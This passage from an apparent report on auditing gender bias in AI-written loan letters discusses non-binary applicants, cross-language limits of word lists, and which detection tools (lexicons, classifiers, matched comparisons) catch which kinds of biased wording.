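Non-binary applicants are largely absent from this evidence. Mahajan's dataset includes only men and women, and *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* leaves non-binary users to future work. Gender polarity places words on a line between "she" and "he", so it has no position for someone who uses "they". Counting "they" would not solve this, because the word also refers to banks, debts and documents. If a memo about Alex Keller, a non-binary applicant, contains "personal circumstances appear unsettled", the auditor needs matching memos about a man and a woman to check whether gender affected the wording. The application would have to signal gender through a pronoun or a title such as "Mx", because a first name seldom does.

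Word lists also work differently in other languages. In Spanish, "in debt" is "endeudada" for a woman and "endeudado" for a man, so an odds ratio would show a gender difference between letters with identical content. Reducing words to their dictionary forms removes this false difference. In Turkish, by contrast, the pronoun "o" means "he", "she" or "it", so counting pronouns gives no information about gender.

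In a small comparison across languages, Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, showed six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. Less consistent answers in Russian could hide a real difference, so the model isn't necessarily fairer in that language. Pauli and colleagues' results in other languages suggest that judges based on language models may be easier to adapt than word lists.

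### Which tools could close the gaps

| Wording | Better lexicon | Better classifier | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded reference to family | Catches known phrases, including lawful ones | Could work if it also reads the loan file | Shows whether the applicant's sex prompts the remark |
| Polite doubt or patronising praise | Catches a few stock phrases | Helps, but less reliably than with insults | Reveals a pattern over many pairs |
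| Smaller suggested loan | No help | Needs the amount requested | Compares the amounts directly |
| Harsher judgement of a figure | Little help | Can label judgements as harsh or lenient | Shows who receives the harsh ones |
| Missing information | No help | Can check for required items | Finds extras that only one person received |
| Quotation, denial or compliance note | Little help | Should handle most cases | Cancels flags that both versions trigger |

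Matched comparisons cover the most gaps in the scores, but a person or a language model has to read the pairs. If a model reads them, the auditor should first replace gendered words with neutral ones, as Pauli and colleagues did. The model should also rate each text separately, because Kondapally and colleagues' results suggest that comparing texts side by side can increase its own bias.

A matched comparison by gender would miss "People on this kind of wage rarely plan ahead" if the sentence appeared in both Maria's and Martin's letters. A classifier for stereotypes about low earners could catch it. Jeung and colleagues' evaluator scores essays for favouritism by socioeconomic status. Across all topics, it matched human labels 90.6% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.7% of the time. But a single contemptuous sentence in an otherwise ordinary letter would probably be harder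 to detect than an essay that argues for one group's superiority.
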